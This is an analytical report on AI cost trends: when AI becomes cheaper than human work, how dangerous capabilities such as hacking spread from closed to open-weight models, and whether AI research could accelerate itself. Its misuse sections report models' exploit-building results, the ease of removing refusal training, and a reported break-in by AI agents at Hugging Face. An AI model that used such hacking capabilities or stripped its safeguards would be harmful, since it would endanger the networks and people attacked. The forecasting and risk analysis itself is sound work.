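Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. If the job is worth $500 to a buyer, the cost has to fall 100-fold.

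| Cost when first possible, relative to what the buyer can afford | Wait at 10-fold a year | Wait at 5-fold | Wait at 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 times | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.0 years | 4.3 years | 6.3 years |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the starting cost, so a large error in that cost changes the wait only moderately. If the AI in the example started at $100,000 and its cost fell 10-fold a year, the wait would rise from 2.0 years to 2.3. An error in the rate matters more, since the wait at 3-fold a year is twice the wait at 10-fold.

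The rate of decline may also change during the wait, because costs have tended to fall fastest for newly reached scores. If the decline slows from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, as in the earlier example, a 100-fold fall takes 1.4 years and a thousandfold fall takes about 2.7 years.

The affordable cost B is what the buyer can spend on the model after paying for checking. If checking the $500 job costs $450, only $50 is left for the model, and the wait rises to three years if the model's cost falls 10-fold a year. If checking costs $500 or more, no fall in the model's cost is enough, because it doesn't make checking cheaper.

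The deployment date is the date a system first does the job well enough, plus the waiting time until it is cheaper than a person. If it is already cheaper on that first date, the waiting time is zero and the forecaster needs only the first date.

### The dispute over agents' costs

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They gave models enough tokens for their success rates to plateau, so the resulting trend measures what models can do, but not whether using them for those tasks would be worth the cost.

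Toby Ord argues that the cost of leading agents may be rising faster than the length of the tasks they can do. He took hourly costs from a METR chart that plots time horizon against spending. An agent's hourly cost is the cost of using it for a task divided by the hours a person would need for the same task. The person costs about $120 an hour.

At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3). The cost rises steeply near the limit of each agent's ability. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour where its curve starts to flatten, and o3 costs $350 an hour for tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, so an attempt at the longer task costs about $240 rather than $10, though the task is only 2.7 times as long. If the two-hour job can be divided into 45-minute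 pieces, an attempt at all of them costs about $26.

This is fairly weak evidence of a trend. It comes from a handful of models, and Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date or fit a trend line. He also suspects that METR's chart overstates the prices of OpenAI's models severalfold, and those models account for his highest figures.

Ord's second argument is about reinforcement learning. As Epoch AI summarises it, this training improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all users, but longer outputs add to the cost of each use.

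Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. In OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, 100 times more computation for answering raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more for training raised it from about 33% to 66%. He concludes that training would need 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from answering. That assumes the training line is exactly half as steep as the answering line. The quoted scores give a factor of about 4,000, so the estimate is sensitive to small errors in reading the chart.

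Denain replied to Ord for Epoch AI in February 2026. He accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first but expects this not to last, because the cost of a given ability falls quickly. He notes that Ord's cost comparison includes only models that were the best available at release, so it can't show how cheaply later models do the same tasks. He also doubts the estimate for reinforcement learning, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and a better training method can make the curve much steeper.

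Denain's evidence was also thin. He supported his "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold yearly decline with one worked comparison, between the two FrontierMath results described earlier. Epoch AI's later estimate of 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks, supports his argument better. But benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models, which Denain says tend to be more brittle. He also suspects that models below some size can't be good general agents, however they are trained.

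Redwood Research disputes that agents are getting less affordable. It estimates that a task at a model's 50% time horizon costs roughly 3% of what a person would charge, with no upward trend. The curves in its post on larger tasks are invented, so they can't confirm this. By Ord's figures, the cost at the agents' cheapest points ranges from 0.3% to 33% of the human cost, and the cost of o3 at its limit reaches 290%. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from which models each side counts and where on their spending curves it measures the cost.

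The waiting-time formula shows how much the disagreement matters. Ord's highest figure is $350 an hour, for o3. Half the attempts fail, so each success costs twice that, or 5.8 times as much as a person. That gap closes in nine months if costs fall 10-fold a year, 13 months at 5-fold and 19 months at 3-fold. Even the case least favourable to agents implies a delay of months rather than decades, as long as checking their work is cheap.

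The delay between an ability first appearing and becoming affordable would grow if each new ability started out more expensive, relative to a person doing the same work, than the last. Suppose this initial relative cost triples each year, while the cost of any fixed ability falls tenfold a year. The delay then grows by ln 3 / ln 10, or about half a year, every year. Abilities that first appear a year apart become affordable about a year and a half apart, so deployment advances about two-thirds as fast as the best demonstrated ability.

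If Redwood Research is right, the fee for running the system does not delay deployment. An attempt that costs 3% of a person's fee and succeeds half the time gives a cost-of-pass of 6% of that fee. The system is then cheaper than the person as long as checking each attempt costs less than 47% of the person's fee. Even if an attempt really cost five times as much, checking could still cost up to 35% of the person's fee.

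### The expenditure horizon

Comparing hourly costs can mislead because an agent may be a bargain for a small improvement and a waste of money for a large one. METR (2026) proposes the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. In symbols, it is the largest x for which:

agent's score at x ≥ person's score at x

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Because the improvements have been small and steady, it is possible to estimate what the next one would cost.

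Two leading contestants told METR that six of their improvements had taken about 24 hours each and cut the time by 9.8% in total. METR combined this with a language model's estimates of the work behind every other record and settled on about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The estimate leaves out computing costs, but the two contestants spent only about $280 per record on computing, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of work.

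METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of running experiments, to improve on the record from March 2026. When it re-tested every claimed gain, those from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only random variation. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%. People would have achieved the same gain for about $3,750, so the agent was much more expensive at the full $10,000 budget.

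The horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the assumption tenfold changes Opus's horizon 120-fold and reverses the order of the two models. The human estimate comes mainly from two people's memories, so the dollar figures are much less reliable than the finding that older models made no real progress and newer ones made a little.

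Lower token prices would have reduced the cost of most runs only slightly. METR reports that experiments made up around 70–90% of that cost, partly because its setup gave agents constant access to 32 chips. If tokens made up the rest, cutting their price tenfold would have lowered the total by 9–27%.

Quality problems also reduced the value of the agents' work. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected some of the other changes because they were tuned too closely to the contest's exact target.

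A buyer can use both agents and people on the same job. METR suggests paying the agent until another dollar would buy more progress from a person, then switching. It calls the money saved up to that point the cost saving. The expenditure horizon doesn't cover people working with an agent's help, which may be the more common form of deployment. It is also undefined if agents outperform people at every budget.

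### What buyers pay for

Spending data show how businesses choose between quality and price. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) covers American companies that manage their spending through Ramp. The average price they paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. The leading models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, but was still higher than at the start of July.

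The average price is lower because of both price cuts and a move to cheaper models. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that from 1 August the average price fell 38% for OpenAI's models and 22% for Anthropic's. A shift from 53% to 45% would lower the average by only 15% even if the other models were free. Most of the fall since August must therefore have other causes, such as price cuts or switching between models of the same class.

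The shift towards mid-priced models suggests that many tasks no longer need the best model. Some companies have told Ramp that their default settings steer employees to cheaper models because those models perform well enough. In August, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* had taken low adoption of Anthropic's expensive Claude Fable 5 as a sign that its extra performance wasn't worth the price to businesses. Low adoption shows only that few businesses had enough work that needed the extra ability to justify the price, not that the ability is useless.

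Other data fit the idea that buyers first require a certain quality and then look for a low price. Vercel, which routes requests from software applications to AI models, describes its customers this way. According to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), open-weight models handled 29% of its tokens in June for under 4% of the spending. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while people translating text or role-playing with a chatbot used much weaker ones.

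Not all buyers are moving away from leading models. Earlier in 2026, the data company YipitData found that large businesses buying through cloud providers were sending a growing share of their tokens to high-end models. The company suggests that these buyers cared more about reliability and trust in the seller than about the price per token. Average token prices across its data had fallen only 6% since the start of the year.

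Price does not seem to be the main obstacle to deployment, since cutting it does not bring in a large amount of new work. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run price elasticity just above one, so a 10% price cut raises token use by slightly more than 10% and total spending barely changes. The effect on total use is probably smaller, because their estimate comes from daily price differences between companies selling the same model and so includes customers who switch seller.

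Ramp's later figures look similar. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that spending on tokens barely grew in August and September, although businesses used more of them. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the average token price then fell 21% in a month, while AI spending rose 1.65% in October. If the two figures cover the same purchases and dates, token use rose by about 29%, an apparent elasticity of 1.1. The lower price probably caused only part of this increase, because use was already growing for other reasons. Over several years, businesses could respond more strongly by redesigning jobs around cheap models.

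Most of the spending is still on programming, where tests often make work easy to check. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Ramp expects that work to rely on cheaper, faster models.

Sellers may also take over some of the risk of failed attempts. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wants business customers to pay for completed work instead of for tokens. OpenAI would bear the cost of retries, so its price per job would have to cover the cost-of-pass. The buyer and OpenAI would still need to agree on what counts as completed work, which is easier for a customer complaint than for a legal opinion.

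## Which component matters for forecasting when dangerous capabilities appear and spread?

A dangerous capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to design biological weapons, first appears when some system can do the task at a price somebody would pay. When this happens depends on the ceiling of the frontier. How many people can use it later depends on how fast its cost falls and whether anyone publishes the parameters of a model that has it. In hacking tests, two leading open-weight models have recently matched closed models released roughly four to seven months earlier.

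### First appearance and later spread

To predict when a dangerous capability will first appear, a forecaster has to extrapolate the scores that systems reach at the largest budget a well-funded actor, such as a government, would spend. Cost trends can't be used for this because the cost of reaching a score can be tracked only after a system has reached it. Tests that cap spending well below that budget would make the forecast date too late.

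Public results can also make a capability seem to appear later than it did. Epoch AI points out that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons. A capability could exist inside a company for months before outsiders can test for it.

Once the capability exists, each actor has to wait until its cost falls to what that actor can spend. Suppose it first costs $10 million to use. A government agency that wants to prepare defences can spend $1 million, a criminal group $100,000 and an individual $1,000. If the cost is divided by g every year, the waiting-time formula gives the agency a lead of:

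lead = ln(agency's budget / attacker's budget) / ln(g)

| Fall in cost per year | Agency waits | Group waits | Individual waits | Agency's lead over the group | Agency's lead over the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 1.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 5.7 years | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |

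If the cost falls at a constant rate, the agency has three times as long to prepare for the individual as for the group. If the fall slows over time, as in the earlier example (from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years), the group gains the capability about nine months after the agency, and the individual about three and a half years after the agency. Well-funded attackers would then gain it sooner, and individuals later, than if the cost fell a steady tenfold a year.

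The formula assumes that the capability starts out too expensive for the agency. If it costs only $100,000 when it first appears, the agency and the group can both afford it immediately, so the agency has no lead and defenders don't get the warning that a higher initial price would give them.

When the price of a capability falls, the number of actors who gain access depends on how many have budgets between the old price and the new one. A tenfold fall from $10 million to $1 million might add some governments and large companies, while one from $1,000 to $100 could add millions of people. A fall from $10 to $1 would add hardly anyone.

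### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this process for the cost of training. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on computation for training:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here fₕ converts money into computation and improves as hardware gets cheaper, and fₐ converts computation into performance and improves with better algorithms. These improvements produce an *access effect*, in which a given performance costs less and so more actors can reach it, and a *performance effect*, in which each actor gets more performance for the same money. Both effects describe the same movement of the accuracy–cost frontier for training, the first as a fall in cost at a fixed score and the second as a rise in score at fixed spending.

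Two of their examples show the speed of the access effect. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or at least 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

Pilz and colleagues then follow a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual as training gets cheaper. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they can spend $100 million, $1 million and $10,000 respectively. Training a model with some new capability costs $1 billion today, and that cost falls tenfold a year. The large developer gets the capability after one year, the company after three and the individual after five. But by year 3, the large developer can train a model that would have cost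 $100 billion at the start, so it may already have found other capabilities. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect large developers to discover most dangerous capabilities first and to stay ahead while earlier capabilities spread.

They allow for exceptions. A specialised model can be dangerous without much computation. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Developers can also miss a capability if they don't test thoroughly, and it may come to light only after the model is widely available.

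The example relies on three simplifying assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues later relax:

- *Each actor's spending stays constant.* In reality, large developers had been doubling their spending on training about every two years. In the invented example, the large developer's 100-fold advantage in spending over the company would become 200-fold after two years if the company's budget didn't grow.
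- *Everyone benefits equally from better efficiency.* Large developers often discover better algorithms first and increasingly keep them secret. Some also design their own chips.
- *Actors can use only models they train themselves.* Most people use models that other companies trained, either through a paid service or by downloading published parameters. Spies or criminals can also steal a model.

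Relaxing the first two assumptions increases the large developers' lead, but relaxing the third can eliminate that lead suddenly, if a developer publishes its best model or somebody steals it.

The lead also shrinks near a performance ceiling, as it does on the measures that Fogelson and colleagues call "meek". Programs that recognise handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. If a dangerous capability reached such a ceiling, defenders could no longer count on having a better model than attackers, but they could still run many more copies of their model.

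Because a few large developers are likely to encounter a dangerous capability first, Pilz and colleagues want governments to require them to test their models for such capabilities and share what they find. There is then time to prepare before the capability spreads, for example by using the strongest models to find and fix security flaws. To avoid shortening that time, Pilz and colleagues advise developers to give the parameters of advanced models only to responsible researchers.

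They don't expect these measures to be enough where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biology. Even a better model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one had designed. Governments might then have to restrict the models themselves or control other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. Leading developers could also agree to pause, but a pause works only while few actors have the capability, and more actors gain it as costs fall.

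### When spending on use also buys performance

The model of Pilz and colleagues covers only the money spent on training. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts now raise scores on many tasks, so performance depends on two amounts:

performance = f(spending on training, spending on use)

An actor who could never afford to train a leading model can pay to run one for a long time. A rich customer might discover a capability that the developer missed by testing with a smaller budget. Large developers are the most likely to find new capabilities first, but only if they spend as much on testing as their richest users might spend on running the model.

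McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at low budgets show how accessible a capability is, including to less wealthy people who would misuse it. A risk assessment therefore needs results at both high and low budgets. A test at one medium budget could miss an attack that only a government could pay for, and it wouldn't show what an individual could do with $10.

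Spending on use matters even more after a developer publishes a model's parameters, because nobody else has to pay to train it. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If training costs fell tenfold a year, someone with $100 would have to wait six years to train an equivalent. If an equally capable model were open-weight, that person would only have to pay to run it. Publishing models also weakens the case for watching the largest computing clusters, since people can run a published model on private machines that no regulator monitors.

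### How far behind are open-weight models?

One rough measure of how fast capabilities spread is the delay between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that this delay had averaged four months since January. The estimate uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

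"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. Noisier data would make the lag look shorter, because real differences would be harder to detect. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind at release under the stricter rule.

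Six months is probably the better figure for a forecast, but it may still be too low. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The figure also can't account for closed models that companies haven't released.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares open and closed models more directly on hacking. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. Each matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set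 of 96 tasks, so the lower limit doesn't explain the result.

Both models did worse on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and wasn't the best closed model for hacking when it was released. The headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

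Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes more recent estimates. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking. It had earlier estimated an average lag of three months in general ability for January 2023 to October 2025.

| Source | What it measures | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
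| Epoch AI | general ability | Jan 2023 – Oct 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | general ability | Jan – May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | up to Sep 2026 | about 7 months |
| AISI | hacking, internal tests | Jan – Sep 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI | hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | almost 7, and at least 7 months |
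| Epoch AI | hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI's results suggest that the lag in hacking has narrowed, but Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range, and the two use different tests. AISI also warns that its results don't cover other capabilities, so they are not a basis for predicting when open-weight models will be able to help with biological weapons. The results also don't show how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

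A lag based on average scores can also hide a larger gap on the most dangerous steps. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involve turning a known software flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

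In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best closed models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. Paying for more attempts could make up for some of this difference. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time. But the 10% estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one success in ten attempts, and its 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 45%.

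### Is price what limits misuse?

The hacking abilities in AISI's tests were already cheap to run when they were new. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimates that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most people who can spend $46 on an attack can also spend $85, so the lower price probably added few potential attackers.

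The loss of safeguards probably matters more. A company that hosts a closed model can monitor its use, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. It loses these options permanently if it publishes the parameters, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks in the joint assessment.

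If a company's safeguards prevent misuse of its closed model, an attacker has to wait for an open-weight model to gain the same capability (the open-weight lag), and then for the cost to fall to what they can afford. Suppose the open-weight model gains the capability six months after the first closed model, and each success then costs $10,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, someone with $1,000 has to wait another year, or 18 months in total. If each success costs $100 instead, the same person waits only the first six months. Attackers may also get around the closed model's safeguards or steal its parameters, so defenders may have less time than the lag.

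Hardware can still be a barrier to running a model privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, over 40 times the memory of a high-end consumer graphics card. Users can rent larger machines, but the rental company could refuse them. The barrier may not last long, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models within a year.

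A model that reaches a high benchmark score at low cost also may not give an attacker much practical help. According to Epoch AI, an attacker has to find a weakness and then build a way to exploit it, and the roughly fifteen hacking benchmarks it gathered mostly measure the ability to build exploits. AISI's simulated networks contain a deliberate route to the target, have no active defenders and don't penalise actions that would set off an alarm. On a real network, a failed attempt could alert the victim, so retrying would be less useful than the calculation for Kimi K3 suggests. In biology, an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skills.

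There is some evidence of practical ability, though. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. This is closer to real misuse than a benchmark score, and many individuals could afford it.

Open-weight models trail the strongest closed models at hacking by about half a year. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, and Kimi K3 was still well behind a month later. These results don't support Uren's claim in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that open-weight models have closed the gap. Some observers nevertheless think it is already too late to keep such abilities away from attackers. In June 2026, the cybersecurity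 agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks, and Uren agrees with them. Their advice to prepare now is sound, because half a year is short compared with the time many organisations need to improve their security.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its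 methods in a week, but a hospital can't. If he is right, a lead of several months over attackers protects only the organisations that can act within that time.

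## Which component matters for forecasting self-accelerating AI research?

AI systems already help develop their successors. Some researchers think this help could become strong enough to keep progress accelerating even with fixed computing hardware and human staff, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this requires AI to become both able to do more of the research and cheaper to run, and that whichever improves more slowly limits progress. Tadepalli estimates that running cost is probably the slower one, but the data can't show whether it is falling fast enough for such an explosion.

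### When each advance is harder than the last

Better AI adds research labour, but each further improvement is harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a simple example. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers AI is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the three doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

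Eth and Davidson express this as the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling time then follows from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| Returns to research (r) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 days | 14.5 months |
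| 1.07 | 29 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 11 hours |

If r is just above 1, progress accelerates only gradually. An r of 0.7 still allows a roughly 30-fold improvement in the first year, so progress could be very fast for a while without sustaining itself. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall below 1 eventually, because there must be some limit to what fixed hardware can do.

### Why neither component is enough alone

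A single measure of research labour implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. *Capability*, α, is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency*, ν, is the amount of work that one unit of computation does on them. Both depend on the level of AI technology, A, which research output R raises over time:

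dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

1 − α = A^(−μ)

ν = c · A^η

Here δ and c are constants, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponents μ and η give the effect of better technology on capability and efficiency.

A last parameter, σ, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Tadepalli assumes that it lies between 0 (not at all) and 1. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a company has L = 100 human researchers. Let X be its computation multiplied by efficiency, measured as the number of human researchers who could do the same work. Research output is then:

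R = 1 / ( α²/X + (1 − α)²/L )

This holds until AI's work is spread so thinly that people have to help with the tasks AI can do. After that, output is L + X.

| Tasks AI can do | AI work (X) | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 364 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 396 |
| 90% | 100 | 200 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 5,525 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a hundredfold gain in efficiency only doubles output. No further gain in efficiency could raise output above 400, because 100 people still have to do the other half. Raising capability from 50% to 90% of tasks without a gain in efficiency does not increase output, because the same amount of AI work has to cover more tasks. Both changes together raise output 28-fold.

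Self-sustaining acceleration requires two ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency ratio = λη / β

capability ratio = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Nobody can observe these exponents directly, but over a period of steady growth the ratios can be calculated from growth rates:

efficiency ratio = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability ratio = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

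The efficiency ratio is Eth and Davidson's r applied to the cost of running AI. The capability ratio is r applied to the limit that human-only tasks place on research. This limit is 400 in the first three rows of the table. The smaller ratio determines whether progress accelerates in the long run.

### The calibration

Tadepalli uses an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year in natural logs, or 2.5-fold. This rate gives half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for running open-weight models and the rest to three estimates of training efficiency. Research input, based on staff numbers at leading AI companies, grows at 0.86 a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an efficiency ratio of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52 in simulations.

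Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Tadepalli also assumes that the lengths of the longer tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human-only work. Tadepalli estimates this fraction at 60%.

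Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. In the calibration, 46% of that growth comes from software and the rest from more training computation. The resulting capability ratio is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The simulations have a lower median, 2.01, because the ranges for σ and the task-length distribution extend further below the central values than above them.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them, only the capability ratio in 37%, only the efficiency ratio in 7%, and neither in 7%. As Tadepalli says, the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Data this noisy, taken from past development, can't support a precise probability.

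The simulations are more useful for showing that efficiency growth is the input that matters most. Learning its true rate alone would reduce the variance in the yes-or-no outcome by 45% on average. Learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%, and the remaining 31% depends on how the inputs combine. Efficiency growth matters so much because its ratio is centred almost exactly on the threshold, while the capability ratio is above 1 in 85% of draws. Acceleration never sustains itself in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it does in 85% of draws in the fastest fifth.

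### How firm is the efficiency rate?

The model holds hardware fixed, so its measure of efficiency excludes cheaper chips and smaller profit margins, which also lower the cost to buyers. Someone who used Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold yearly fall in cost as the efficiency gain would get a ratio of 3.0 and wrongly conclude that the condition is easily met.

The model also defines efficiency more broadly than cost at a fixed score, because it treats an AI that does a task brilliantly as equivalent to one that does it adequately at lower cost. Judgement about which research to pursue would count only as efficiency, even if it were better than a human's. All four source estimates hold performance fixed, so they miss such gains, and the true ratio could be higher than 1.07.

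Other choices could raise or lower the ratio. The table shows the ratio recalculated with one change at a time, using the results for open-weight models described earlier.

| Change | Efficiency growth (log) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Equal weight for all four estimates | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Only the estimate from open-weight prices | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Lowest estimate after removing hardware gains (2.6-fold) | 0.81 | 0.94 |
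| Highest estimate after removing hardware gains (4.1-fold) | 1.04 | 1.21 |
| All open-weight models, not only those on the frontier | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Research input includes computation for experiments | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Several reasonable changes move the ratio across the threshold. The frontier filter matters most, and it comes from a single price study covering 19 months. The two growth rates are also mismatched, because the efficiency estimate relies heavily on open-weight models while the staff numbers come from leading companies, including OpenAI, that mostly sell closed models.

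The simulated range is probably too narrow as well. Tadepalli averages the uncertainty within each source but leaves out the disagreement between sources. As a result, the 95% range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes the lowest of the four estimates, 0.09.

That lowest estimate deserves more attention than its one-sixth weight suggests. It comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which another team led by Gundlach retrained older model designs with and without individual improvements. Almost all of the gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023 depended on training at a larger scale. Without that dependence, the gain was only 2.6-fold over the whole period. If the same is true of future improvements, a company with fixed hardware would soon run out of them. But researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their budgets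 were growing, and they might look for different ones if their hardware stopped growing.

Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow AI progress could target efficiency, since in the model a 6% cut in the efficiency ratio would prevent an explosion. That figure assumes the central estimate of the ratio is correct. If the true ratio were 2.52, the top of the range, the cut would have to be 60%.

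### Is capability really growing fast enough?

The evidence that capability is growing fast enough is also weaker than a ratio of 3.45 suggests. Tadepalli fits the distribution of task lengths to 15 METR tasks that take people more than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. The fit implies that tasks longer than 40 hours make up only about 4% of research work. That seems low for a field with projects that last months, unless most of them can be split into short, separate pieces. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

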